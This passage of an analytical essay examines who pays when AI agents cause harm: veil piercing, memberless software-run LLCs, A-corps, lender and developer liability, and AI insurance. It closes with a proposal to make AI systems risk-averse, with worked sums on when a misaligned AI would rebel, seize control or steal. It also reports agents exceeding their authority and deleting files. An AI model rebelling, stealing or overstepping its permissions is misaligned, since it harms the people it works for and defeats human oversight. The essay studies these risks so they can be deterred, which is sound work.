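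Existing law gives victims several ways to claim from someone other than the company. Limited liability doesn't protect people from claims over their own carelessness, so an owner who personally set up the agent and skipped an obvious check might owe the remaining $97,000. This claim works best against the owner of a one-person business. An investor or parent company that left the set-up to someone else has a better defence.

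Courts can also order the return of money if an owner withdrew it to cheat creditors, or if the withdrawal left the company with too little for the business it was doing. Profits withdrawn years before the accident are harder to recover.

In extreme cases, a court may ignore the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Straight Arrow News that a parent's liability would depend partly on whether it had kept up the formalities of a separate company and whether the subsidiary had acted as the parent expected (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

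Thin funding alone may not be enough to make a company's owner personally liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court ruled that this did not by itself make him personally liable. An owner who ran ten agents through ten companies would have much the same defence.

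### Companies with no human members

An owner who abandons a company at least existed. Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that US law already allows a company with no human owner. The technique uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, can largely write its internal rules:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person and the LLC adopt an agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
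3. The person leaves, and the LLC continues without members.

The program still has no legal rights, but it controls an LLC that can own property and make contracts. Bayern (2021) argues in *In the Company of Robots* that this arrangement works under existing law, no matter how unintelligent the software is.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects some lawyers' argument that courts would find a way to stop such a company, either because it is too far outside legal experience or because judges would fear a robot takeover. In a post for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) adds that requiring human members would achieve little. A founder could give the LLC thousands of members who may act only unanimously, which would leave them powerless in practice. A company formed in one state can usually operate in others, so only one state would need to allow such companies.

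In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki accepts that Bayern showed how to set up a company controlled by an algorithm, but wants to ban such companies, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also worries that they would move to wherever the rules were weakest.

No court seems to have ruled on an LLC of this kind. A victim would be worse off with it than with an abandoned company, because it has no owner whose other assets a court could reach. The founder might be liable for releasing it carelessly, but the victim would have to find the founder. A bank might refuse to open an account without a human to identify, but the LLC could hold its money in a crypto wallet instead.

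Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 that would allow such companies openly. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), human shareholders would be optional, but even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human representative for some acts and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

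President Milei argues that regulators could control a named company more easily than software operating out of sight. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) think his proposal would instead create a laboratory of impunity. The proposal was still a bill in late September.

The promoter's unlimited liability is a weak safeguard because claimants can recover only what the promoter owns. A founder could recruit someone who owns only $500 to take the role. The liability also may not cover an accident three years later if it covers only obligations that exist when the company forms.

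### The algorithmic corporation

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also propose companies run by AI agents, but with identifiable human owners whom victims can find. Such a company, which they call an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and an act would count as the A-corp's only if it had a certificate made with that key. Suppose an agent orders $80 of paper cups, signing the order with a limited permission that the A-corp's managing agent has issued, perhaps for purchases of up to $100. The seller checks the signature against a public registry, which also records who owns the A-corp. The A-corp isn't bound by an order that fails this check, but if the order passes, it cannot claim that a junior agent exceeded its powers. A seller who isn't paid can sue the A-corp, and a court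 can seize what it owns.

The registry would make defendants easier to find, at least for agents that use it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect many agents to avoid it, so they think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to register. Businesses that deal with an agent would have to check its certificate, and those that didn't might share liability for any harm it caused.

Finding the owner is only part of the aim. An owner can't watch every decision an agent makes, so Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also want the agent to have something to lose. Their argument runs as follows:

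1. An agent is something that behaves in ways that promote a goal.
2. Almost every goal requires resources such as money and computing, and an agent without computing can't run at all.
3. If the A-corp holds those resources, a court can take them when the A-corp causes harm.
4. An agent that can foresee this will avoid harm that would set back its goal.

The argument does not require the agent to feel fear or be conscious. It also implies that the agent holding the main key has a reason to be careful with it, since another agent with different goals could use it to spend everything the A-corp owns. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect selection to remove A-corps whose agents misjudge this, because badly run A-corps will run out of money and disappear.

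The four state bans on AI personhood may not prevent such companies because, as AI Frontiers notes, they don't address whether a non-person can run a corporation. The Ohio and Missouri bills would prohibit AI managers.

### What an A-corp has to lose

The argument is correct but incomplete, because an A-corp can lose only what it has. If the agent in the checking example ran an A-corp with $500, checking would cost $2,000 and reduce the A-corp's expected loss by only $20 a year. Like Shavell's human owner, the A-corp would need more than $50,000 at stake before checking became worthwhile.

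The value of an A-corp's future operations can count towards the $50,000. An A-corp with $5,000 in cash and future operations worth $60,000 would do the checking if an accident would put it out of business. But if a copy of the agent could pursue the same goal through another A-corp, losing this one would matter much less. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the costs of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage agents from creating many of them, but they don't propose a minimum amount of capital.

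They expect customers to avoid poorly funded A-corps when a lot is at stake. This could protect a business placing a large order, but they acknowledge that a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no choice about which A-corp to deal with.

Selection removes careless A-corps slowly, and only after they have caused harm. Suppose 100 A-corps each have $3,000 and pay out their profits, and half of them do the checking. If each closes after its first accident, about 45 of the careful ones and 30 of the careless ones will remain after ten years. The 20 careless ones that closed will have caused about $2 million of harm, of which their victims will have recovered about $60,000. If the owners replace every A-corp that closes, the selection disappears.

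An owner can also empty an A-corp before anything goes wrong, and the agent can't prevent this if the owner is free to remove the money. *How to Count AIs* concedes that an owner who doesn't share the agent's goals might take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down.

It is also uncertain how well today's agents protect their resources. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib offer sceptics an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but Claudius and many agents in the leveraged trading fleet were careless with the money they held. More capable agents may guard their assets better, but they will also notice more readily when they have little to lose.

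Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would give owners limited liability by default. Courts could still make owners pay if the owners had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Owners who ordered the harm, or carelessly created the AI system that caused it, would also remain liable.

One of their reasons is that liability cannot deter an owner who had no practical way to prevent the harm. This overlooks that the owner in Shavell's model also decides whether to run the activity at all. An owner who can't make an agent safer can still switch it off, and has more reason to if its accidents would cost the owner $100,000 instead of $500. Their other reason is that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents. They would allow owners' liability to be extended, or even made unlimited, if experience shows a need.

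### Making owners or developers pay the rest

Hansmann and Kraakman would impose unlimited liability when a company harms strangers, with each shareholder paying in proportion to their shares. If an accident leaves $97,000 unpaid, someone with 40% of the shares would owe $38,800. Owners would then have a reason to monitor the agent themselves or pay someone to do it. The history of bank shareholders suggests that this kind of liability can reduce risk-taking.

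The main objection to making the owners pay is that they may also be unable to. Rich investors could lend to the company instead of owning it, and leave the shares with people who have no assets. If there are many small shareholders, collecting from them may cost more than they owe.

A developer usually has more money than a small operator, and it can change the model and choose its customers. If the developer had to pay whatever the operator's company could not, the operator in the checking example would cost it an average of $4,850 a year (5% × $97,000) while paying $240 in subscriptions. With checking, the average falls to $970. The developer could therefore charge $3,880 less to operators who check their agents' work, and even an operator with an empty company would spend $2,000 worth of time on checking to get that discount.

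In this arrangement the developer monitors the operators, and the discount works only if the developer can tell which operators really do the checking. This is the main difficulty, because the operator chooses the agent's task, tools and money, and may not want the developer to see them. A developer who can't tell careful operators from careless ones would have to charge everyone more or refuse risky uses. Neither option is open to a developer who has released a model for anyone to download. The Missouri bill's definition would leave out many such developers, because it excludes those who release a system free under an approved open-source licence.

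### Making lenders pay

A lender might also monitor the operator, because it can set conditions before lending. However, Pitchford showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) that making lenders liable for a borrower's accidents can make accidents more frequent.

Suppose an operator borrows $50,000 at no interest for a company that will be worth $100,400 at the end of the year. The agent and the cost of checking are the same as before, and the lender can't see whether the operator checks. An accident would leave the operator with nothing.

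If the lender collects before victims do, it asks for only $50,000 back, and the operator keeps $50,400 in a year without an accident. Checking makes an accident-free year 4 percentage points more likely, which is worth $2,016 to the operator, slightly more than checking costs.

Now suppose the lender must cover whatever the victims can't collect from the company. An accident would leave the lender with only $400, so even if it expects the operator to check, it must ask for about $50,500 in years without an accident. The operator then keeps about $49,900 in those years. Checking is worth only $1,996 to the operator, so it stops checking, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 5%.

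The margins in this example are deliberately thin, but in general a lender that bears more of the harm charges more, which leaves the borrower with less to lose. Pitchford therefore favoured making lenders liable for only part of the harm. The result also depends on the lender being unable to see what the borrower does. A trading platform that lends to an agent can watch every position and refuse dangerous orders, so making it liable for trading losses could work well. The platform would know much less about false invoices sent by other agents with the same operator.

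### Making all frontier developers pay together

Some harms could be too large for even a rich developer to pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) causes a catastrophe and can't pay in full, the others should cover the rest. US states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, whose guaranty associations pay policyholders when a member fails.

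Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage. If a developer caused that much harm and could pay only $50 billion, its rivals would owe the other $75 billion, divided according to how risky each one was. A rival responsible for 20% of that shortfall would pay $15 billion. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI.

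Developers would then have a reason to monitor each other. They might agree on outside audits, share safety tools, or set up a mutual insurance fund that charged riskier members more, as some large law firms do. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so Friedman would add an explicit exemption for agreements on safety.

A developer whose rivals will cover part of its losses may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman would deal with this mainly by making the responsible developer use up its own money before the others paid anything. The developer would then lose as much as it does today, and its victims would collect more. Friedman also considers helping a developer before it fails, for instance if it were close to an important safety discovery, but that would bring back the moral hazard unless the developer had to repay the others.

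The formula for each developer's share is a harder problem, because computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is. Two developers of the same size would owe the same share even if one tested its models thoroughly and the other barely tested them. Monitoring could correct this only if rivals could inspect each other's operations, and each has commercial reasons to refuse.

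The scheme also depends on a court first finding a developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It would not help the victim of a $100,000 accident if the only defendant were an abandoned company with $3,000, because no frontier developer would have failed to pay. All the developers together might also be unable to pay for a catastrophe as costly as the coronavirus pandemic was in the US, an estimated $16 trillion.

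## Capital, collateral and insurance requirements

Operators who must put up more of their own money have less reason to gamble, even if nobody monitors the agent. In the $100 example from the section on borrowing, the operator switches to the safe project once their own stake passes $22.

Let s be the stake, so that the debt is 100 − s. The safe project returns $104, which leaves the operator:

104 − (100 − s) = 4 + s

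The risky project returns $130 or $60 at even odds. With a stake below $40, the bad outcome leaves the operator nothing, so on average they expect:

½ × (130 − (100 − s)) = 15 + ½s

The safe project is better if:

4 + s > 15 + ½s, which means s > $22

The operator always gets back each extra dollar it stakes on the safe project, but only half the time on the risky one. A minimum stake of $22 caps leverage at about 4.5x.

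### Why a fixed minimum can stop working

The $22 stake applies only to this gamble. A riskier project can require a much larger stake, even if its average return is lower.

| Riskiest project available | Average return | Stake needed | Highest safe leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 or $60, even odds | $95 | $22 | 4.5x |
| $180 or $0, even odds | $90 | $72 | 1.4x |
| 10% chance of $900, otherwise $0 | $90 | $84 | 1.2x |

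The size of the loss doesn't affect these figures, as long as it exceeds the stake. If the first project returned $130 or nothing, a stake of just over $22 would still be enough to make the operator choose the safe project.

A platform that bases its minimum stake on the riskiest asset it lists must raise that minimum when it lists a riskier one. If the agent can also spend the money elsewhere, the lender may not know the riskiest option. A hard limit on what the agent may buy would solve this, because the lender could then calculate the stake from a known list.

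Losses can also make a sufficient stake too small. Suppose an operator puts up $25, borrows $75 and then loses $5. With $95 left to invest at the same percentage returns, the operator expects $23.80 from the safe project and $24.25 from the risky one, so the risky one is now the better choice for the operator. The lender could then demand more money, but an operator who can't pay would have to sell, which can set off the chain of forced sales described earlier.

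### Minimum assets for people who might harm strangers

Accident victims have no loan contract in which to demand a minimum stake, so the law would have to require one. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) analysed a rule that bars anyone with too few assets from a risky activity.

In the checking example, $2,000 of checking cuts the yearly chance of $100,000 of harm from 5% to 1%. Under strict liability, owners do this checking if they have more than $50,000 to lose. If the law required owners to have slightly more than $50,000 at stake, every owner who met the requirement would check.

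The rule would also shut out useful businesses. An owner with $30,000 doesn't check their agent, which then does an average of $5,000 of harm a year. Stopping the agent is a gain if it brings in only $2,000 a year, as in the earlier example, but if it brings in $8,000, stopping it loses $3,000 a year.

Shavell proved that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. If the possible harm is $100,000, an owner with $99,000 behaves almost exactly like one with $100,000, so excluding the owner with $99,000 prevents almost no harm and loses whatever useful work their agent does. Sometimes it is best to have no minimum, because in Shavell's model a minimum helps only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care, which is $5,000 a year in this example.

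The model assumes that the state can see what each person owns. Pseudonymous wallets make that hard, and a company's owner could deposit $50,000 on the day the company registers and withdraw the money a week later. A workable rule would have to keep the money in place for as long as victims might claim it.

### Insurance helps most when the insurer can see

An owner with $30,000 could also meet a $100,000 requirement by insuring the other $70,000. Risk-neutral owners with too few assets won't buy such cover voluntarily, so the law would have to compel them. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommended compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

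If the insurer can see whether the owner checks the agent's work, it can adjust the premium to match. Counting the premium and the owner's own money at risk, the owner expects to pay $5,000 a year without checking and $1,000 with checking. Checking saves $4,000 and costs $2,000, so even this owner checks the work.

Compulsory insurance can make accidents more common if the insurer can't see whether the owner checks the agent. An uninsured owner with $60,000 would check. With a policy that pays the full $100,000, an accident costs the owner nothing, so they stop checking and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 5%. The insurer expects this and charges a $5,000 premium.

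The effect is smaller under the rule that Shavell mainly studied, in which the owner's assets count towards the requirement. But paying the premium still leaves the owner with less to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 faces a possible liability of $1 million and pays a $30,000 premium, so they can now lose only $170,000 in an accident.

A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, can restore the incentive. In the checking example, it would have to exceed $50,000, because checking saves the owner only 4% of the deductible. An owner with $30,000 couldn't pay that much. Deductibles therefore work worst for owners with few assets, who are the ones compulsory insurance is meant to reach.

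Even an insurer that can't observe care can improve the decision whether to run the agent. The owner with $30,000 would now expect to pay $5,000 a year, so they would run an agent that brings in $8,000 but not one that brings in $2,000. The asset minimum would have kept them from running either. Shavell concluded that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset minimum if insurers can observe care, but that either may be better if they can't.

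Insurers in other fields charge less for care they can verify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. Agents are harder to inspect. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li points out that they leave a thin record of what they did and may not behave the same way twice.

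*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Shavell's, but for professional firms that use AI and promise to pay for errors their staff fail to catch. The promise can show clients that a firm has kept skilled staff, since a firm without them would expect to pay more often. In Bauer's theoretical model, the range of jobs for which one promise can show this depends on the firm's own capital plus the insurer's capital multiplied by the probability that an audit reveals the firm's quality. If a firm has $1 million, its insurer provides $10 million, and that probability is 20%, the range is as wide as it would be with $3 million of the firm's own capital, ignoring the insurer's fees. Without an audit, the insurer's capital does not widen the range.

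### Collateral protects the lender, not the stranger

Suppose a crypto platform lends an operator $100 for an agent to invest, but only against $150 of ether. The operator no longer gains from the risky project, because after the bad outcome they must add $40 to the remaining $60 to get the ether back. They expect to lose $5 on the risky project and gain $4 on the safe one. The platform loses money only if the ether's price falls by more than a third before the platform can sell it.

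Suppose the agent wastes the $100 and also does $1,000 of harm to a stranger. The platform collects first, like the lender in the taxi example, so it takes $100 of the ether and leaves at most $50 for the stranger. If the operator had never borrowed, the stranger could have claimed the whole $150.

### Deposits that an operator can forfeit

A deposit can protect other people if the operator loses it when the agent misbehaves, especially if the money goes to the victims. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents put up cryptocurrency as security for damages, with larger deposits for agents with poor records.

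*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) models collateral deposits for companies that provide services on a blockchain. Each company must deposit a minimum amount. It has to wait to withdraw the money, so it can't leave before anyone notices a failure. When the system records a failure, a smart contract (a program that moves money under set conditions) takes some or all of the deposit. The company can't work again until it tops up the deposit.

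Although the punishment doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out, somebody still has to decide whether a failure occurred. Software can check whether a payment arrived on time, but it can't reliably tell whether an invoice was for real work or whether an email misled a customer. Xu notes that the verifier may itself be an automated system that nobody can take to court. A platform has an incentive to find fault if it keeps forfeited deposits, and to overlook fault if it depends on fees from busy operators. A court is more neutral, but the waiting period might end before it rules.

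Wrong decisions can be expensive for honest operators. If the decision-maker wrongly takes a $5,000 deposit after one in every hundred honest jobs, an honest operator loses an average of $50 per job, which may be more than the job earns.

Locking up money also costs the operator the income it could earn elsewhere, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) shows that this can make a deposit encourage misconduct instead of deterring it. Suppose an operator values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and must leave $1,000 locked up for as long as it behaves honestly. If the money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the lost income is worth $500 today. That is less than the $1,000 the operator would forfeit by misbehaving, so the deposit deters misconduct. If the money could earn 15%, the lost income is worth $1,500. The operator would rather forfeit the deposit than leave it locked up, and a larger deposit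 would make misconduct more attractive.

### Whose loss the agent counts

Because the agent owns nothing, the deposit is normally the operator's money. The risk of losing it gives the operator a reason to choose the agent, its instructions and its limits carefully, but affects the agent's own choices only if the agent's objective includes that loss.

Suppose the operator in the $100 example has a stake of $30. An agent that maximises the operator's expected final balance chooses the safe project, which leaves the operator with $34, over the risky one, which leaves $30 on average. But if the agent is scored on profit, with any loss counted as zero, the safe project scores 4 and the risky one averages 15, so the agent chooses the risky one regardless of the size of the operator's stake.

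Some proposals try to give the agent something of its own to lose. Xu suggests that agents without assets could pledge their reputation, but an operator can abandon a bad reputation by starting a copy of the agent under a new key. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing time, which they would forfeit if they broke a contract, but it leaves the detailed design to later work. Such a deposit would restrain an agent only if the agent acted to preserve its computing time.

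### Setting a price from the agent's actions

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose that insurers observe care and set prices by using logs of what an agent does. Software scores each action, giving most weight to whether anyone can undo it, so deleting a database counts for far more than reading one. It then combines the scores with what the customer could lose. The expected claim is:

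p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the size of the loss, p is the probability of a loss, D is the deductible, and C is the most the policy pays before the customer's share, ρ, is subtracted. If it is unclear whether the agent caused the loss, v reduces the claim.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss clearly caused by the agent. If the policy has a $10,000 deductible, a $50,000 limit and a 20% customer share, the insurer pays 80% of $50,000, or $40,000, and the customer bears the other $60,000. The expected claim is $400.

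The premium also includes a fraction of the average claim in the worst 5% of cases, to help pay for bad years. That average is $8,000 here, because one in five of those cases brings a $40,000 claim. If the insurer adds 30% of that average ($2,400) to the expected claim ($400), the premium is $2,800, seven times the expected claim.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, a single price for all customers differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task. Setting prices from the logs reduced that average to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000–20,000 per task, which would drive them away and leave the insurer with the riskiest customers.

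Better prices did not prevent any harm. In logs from 1,000 real coding tasks, using the scores to decide when to intervene cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while requiring review of only 18.8% of tasks.

Xu and colleagues set these dollar amounts using public incidents and their own rules, not insurers' claims, so the $569 mainly shows that prices based on the logs can reproduce those rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but this did not confirm the amounts. The method also needs an agent with a narrow, defined job, because an insurer can't compare the records of agents with open-ended jobs.

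*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) also relies on a simulation, in which language models play firms choosing between quotes. Its policies have deductibles and limits too. Its main pricing multiplier, which is assumed rather than estimated from claims, is 2.95 and covers expected losses, extreme losses, expenses and the cost of capital.

Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach until insurers have enough claims to learn from. An insurer would use realistic tests to estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attempts to break it to estimate how much damage it could do.

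### Operators who try to cheat the insurer

An operator who knows how the insurer sets prices can try to manipulate them. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies contracts that charge for each risky action and identifies five ways to cheat:

1. Split a large action into small ones.
2. Wait to see the charge before choosing the "safe" action that the contract compares it with.
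3. Spread actions over several accounts.
4. Use a model whose commands often fail before the insurer can price them.
5. Declare a reliable model and run a worse one.

In Chen's example of an agent that issues refunds, the operator pays 50 cents for every dollar an account refunds above $100. An operator that spreads $1,000 of refunds evenly over ten accounts pays nothing. If the insurer combines the accounts and charges 50 cents on every dollar, the operator pays $500 however it divides the refunds. This works only if the insurer knows the accounts belong to the same operator.

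A contract that counted failed commands as safe behaviour would reward the operator for using an unreliable model, so Chen adds a fee for each failure. In one set of Chen's test runs, about 36% of Kimi-K2.5's commands were invalid.

To deter false reports about the model, the penalty must be at least:

what the operator gains by lying / the probability that the insurer detects it

If an operator saves $2,000 by lying to its insurer about using a cheaper model, and the insurer detects the lie 10% of the time, the penalty must be at least $20,000 to deter it. If the insurer can never detect the lie, no penalty is large enough. An operator who owns $5,000 can't pay a $20,000 penalty, so the insurer would need to hold the $20,000 as a deposit. Chen's evidence comes from proofs and sandbox runs, not from insurance claims.

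### What insurers sold in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that didn't mention AI. An insurer that never asked about agents can't have charged for them properly or rewarded operators who take care. (Three of the authors, including the lead author, work for a company that maintains a safety standard for agents.)

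Insurers have begun to exclude these risks. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard US general liability insurance forms. Their definition covers any system trained on data that can create content or responses, so it appears to include agents. Several large insurers have filed their own versions, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. According to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies by November, and most businesses had not checked their cover.

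Cyber insurance may not cover the losses an AI agent causes. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents raise new questions about this. An agent that deletes its operator's files may have had permission to use them, so the deletion may not count as a hack.

Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, with limits of up to $50 million. In November 2026, Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it covers both the business's own losses and claims by others, for instance if an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. It is less clear whether the policy would pay for a reckless purchase that the operator had allowed. *Cowbell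 launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) says the policy covers situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out.

The start-up Harbor is closer to Shavell's case of an insurer that can observe how much care the insured takes. It raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

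Few businesses seem to have bought such policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risks. She said that most companies had not bought AI-specific cover and that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Lack of interest is probably not the main reason, since more than 90% of business leaders in a survey that Trout and colleagues cite wanted insurance for generative AI.

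### When one fault hits every customer

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. A fault in one model could therefore lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays an average of $1 million a year, and its chance of paying more than $2 million in any year is below 1 in 500. Now suppose all the operators run the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that causes the loss for all of them. The average is still $1 million, but about once in a hundred years the insurer owes $100 million.

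The insurer would need about $98 million more in reserve to be able to pay. If holding that money costs 5% a year, each operator's premium rises by $4,900, on top of the $1,000 for expected claims. Signing up more operators who use the same model doesn't help, because the bill for a shared fault grows with the number of customers. Spreading customers over several models would help if the models' faults were unrelated.

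Many businesses reduce the danger by keeping a model from a second developer ready as a backup, and developers have reduced it by quickly fixing flaws that researchers found. A backup can keep a business running, but it can't reverse payments that a faulty agent has already made.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the developer's model for now. To apply this exclusion, an insurer would need logs detailed enough to distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake in the operator's setup. They also suggest separate arrangements for the largest losses, including government support and a fund shared by developers.

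Such exclusions could also undermine compulsory insurance. If every policy on sale excluded faults in the model, an operator with $30,000 could meet the legal requirement and still be unable to pay a victim when the model failed.

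## Training agents to avoid risk

Capital and insurance rules change what the operator stands to lose. A developer can also try to change the agent's preferences so that it turns down gambles even when no outside limit prevents them.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. It recommends that developers try to make AI systems risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. The proposal is meant to address misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and might try to seize control from humans. Its purpose is not prudent money management, but the same mathematics applies to an agent that trades with a loan.

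### A small payment against an unlimited prize

Suppose an AI system believes that rebelling would give it a 50% chance of gaining enormous resources and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Its developer offers to pay it to cooperate instead. If the system were risk-neutral and the prize were the whole universe, the developer would have to offer more than half the universe.

The offer can be much smaller if each extra dollar matters less to the system than the one before. Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

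u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, u is the value it puts on that wealth, and α sets how risk-averse it is. The system picks the option with the highest average u. If α is 0.01, the first $100 raises u from 0 to 0.63 and the second raises it to 0.86, but no amount of money can raise it above 1.

A 50% chance of unlimited wealth is therefore worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developer will really pay the x dollars it promised. It cooperates if:

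0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which means x > $393.18

An offer of $394 is enough to deter the system from rebelling, however large the prize. If the system discounts future payments by 10% a year, this equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

No payment would work if the system thought it was more likely to rebel successfully than to get paid. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems might be that confident, but hopes developers can make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals or help with safety research.

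### Why this kind of risk aversion

The upper limit on u is one reason to choose CARA. Without it, a large enough prize could always outweigh the developer's offer.

A CARA system also stays just as risk-averse as it gets richer. It makes the same choice about a gamble whether it has $1 or $1 million, whereas people often accept gambles as millionaires that they would have refused when poor. This makes training easier, because a developer can work out which gamble the system should choose without knowing how much money it thinks it has.

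Forethought also argues that a clever system would have little reason to abandon CARA. A CARA agent's preferences are consistent, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. If it would refuse a gamble once, it would also refuse a thousand independent copies of that gamble, whereas some other risk-averse agents would accept the thousand because the results should average out.

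α can be too high or too low. Suppose a system can either behave well for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It behaves well if α is 0.01 but steals if α is 0.1, because it then cares too much about the likelihood of getting something. If α is 0.000001, the system is almost risk-neutral for stakes of $1,000, and the developer would have to offer about $3.94 million to prevent the rebellion.

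### The borrower's gamble again

In the borrowing example, the safe project turns the operator's $10 stake into $14, while the risky one turns it into either $40 or nothing, with equal probability. Suppose the agent applied CARA to this money, with α = 0.01.

Safe: 1 − e^(−0.14) = 0.131

Risky: ½ × (1 − e^(−0.40)) = 0.165

The agent still gambles, because it is nearly risk-neutral about sums this small. The table shows what happens when the stake and the loan grow together. Its fourth column gives the certain amount that the agent values as much as the risky project.

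| Stake and loan | Safe project leaves | Risky project leaves | Risky project is worth | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $90 | $14 | $40 or $0 | $18.01 | Risky |
| $32 and $288 | $44.80 | $128 or $0 | $44.78 | Safe, barely |
| $100 and $900 | $140 | $400 or $0 | $67.50 | Safe |

The agent switches to the safe project once all the sums are about 3.2 times larger. Risk aversion can therefore cancel the incentive to take risks that capped losses create, but only if α suits the amounts at stake.

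An operator could defeat this by dividing the money among several agents. Suppose ten agents each have a $10 stake and a $90 loan, and all choose risky projects that succeed or fail together. Each agent values its gamble at $18.01 and accepts it. Together they have taken the gamble in the last row, which a single agent with the same α would refuse.

An α that is too high causes a different problem. Take the owner in the checking example, who has $30,000 to lose and can spend $2,000 worth of time to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An agent with an α of 0.01 would consider a 5% chance of losing $30,000 as bad as a certain loss of $29,700, and a 1% chance as bad as a certain loss of $29,540. It would spend only about $160 on the reduction, so it would skip the checking, although it would pay $5,000 for insurance that removed the risk completely.

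With an α of 0.0001, the two figures are $6,700 and $1,747, so the agent would do the checking, although a risk-neutral owner with $30,000 would not. Moderate risk aversion can therefore make an agent more careful, but the α that Forethought uses to deter a rebellion would be a bad choice for running this company.

### Losses that fall on someone else

Suppose the operator with the $10 stake can choose between two risky projects. Both return $130 half the time. When they fail, the first returns $60 and the second returns nothing. The operator gets $40 or nothing from either project, so the agent values both at 0.165. The lender loses $30 when the first fails and $90 when the second fails, but the agent has no reason to prefer the first at any value of α.

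Risk aversion can lead an agent to harm others. Suppose an agent can earn a certain $14 through an action that has a 50% chance of costing a supplier $50. Its alternative is a gamble that harms nobody and pays either $30 or nothing, with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble, which pays $15 on average. A risk-averse agent with an α of 0.01 values the gamble at only $13.88, so it takes the $14 and exposes the supplier to the possible loss.

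Risk aversion is therefore no substitute for counting other people's losses in the agent's score.

### What training has achieved so far

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that learns caution with small sums stays cautious with enormous ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then had it choose between a cautious option and a small chance of enormous wealth, with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than in training.

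The untrained model chose the cautious option about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% after training on worked answers, and to 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, without further training, raised the rate to 39%. The effects were similar in four other small models.

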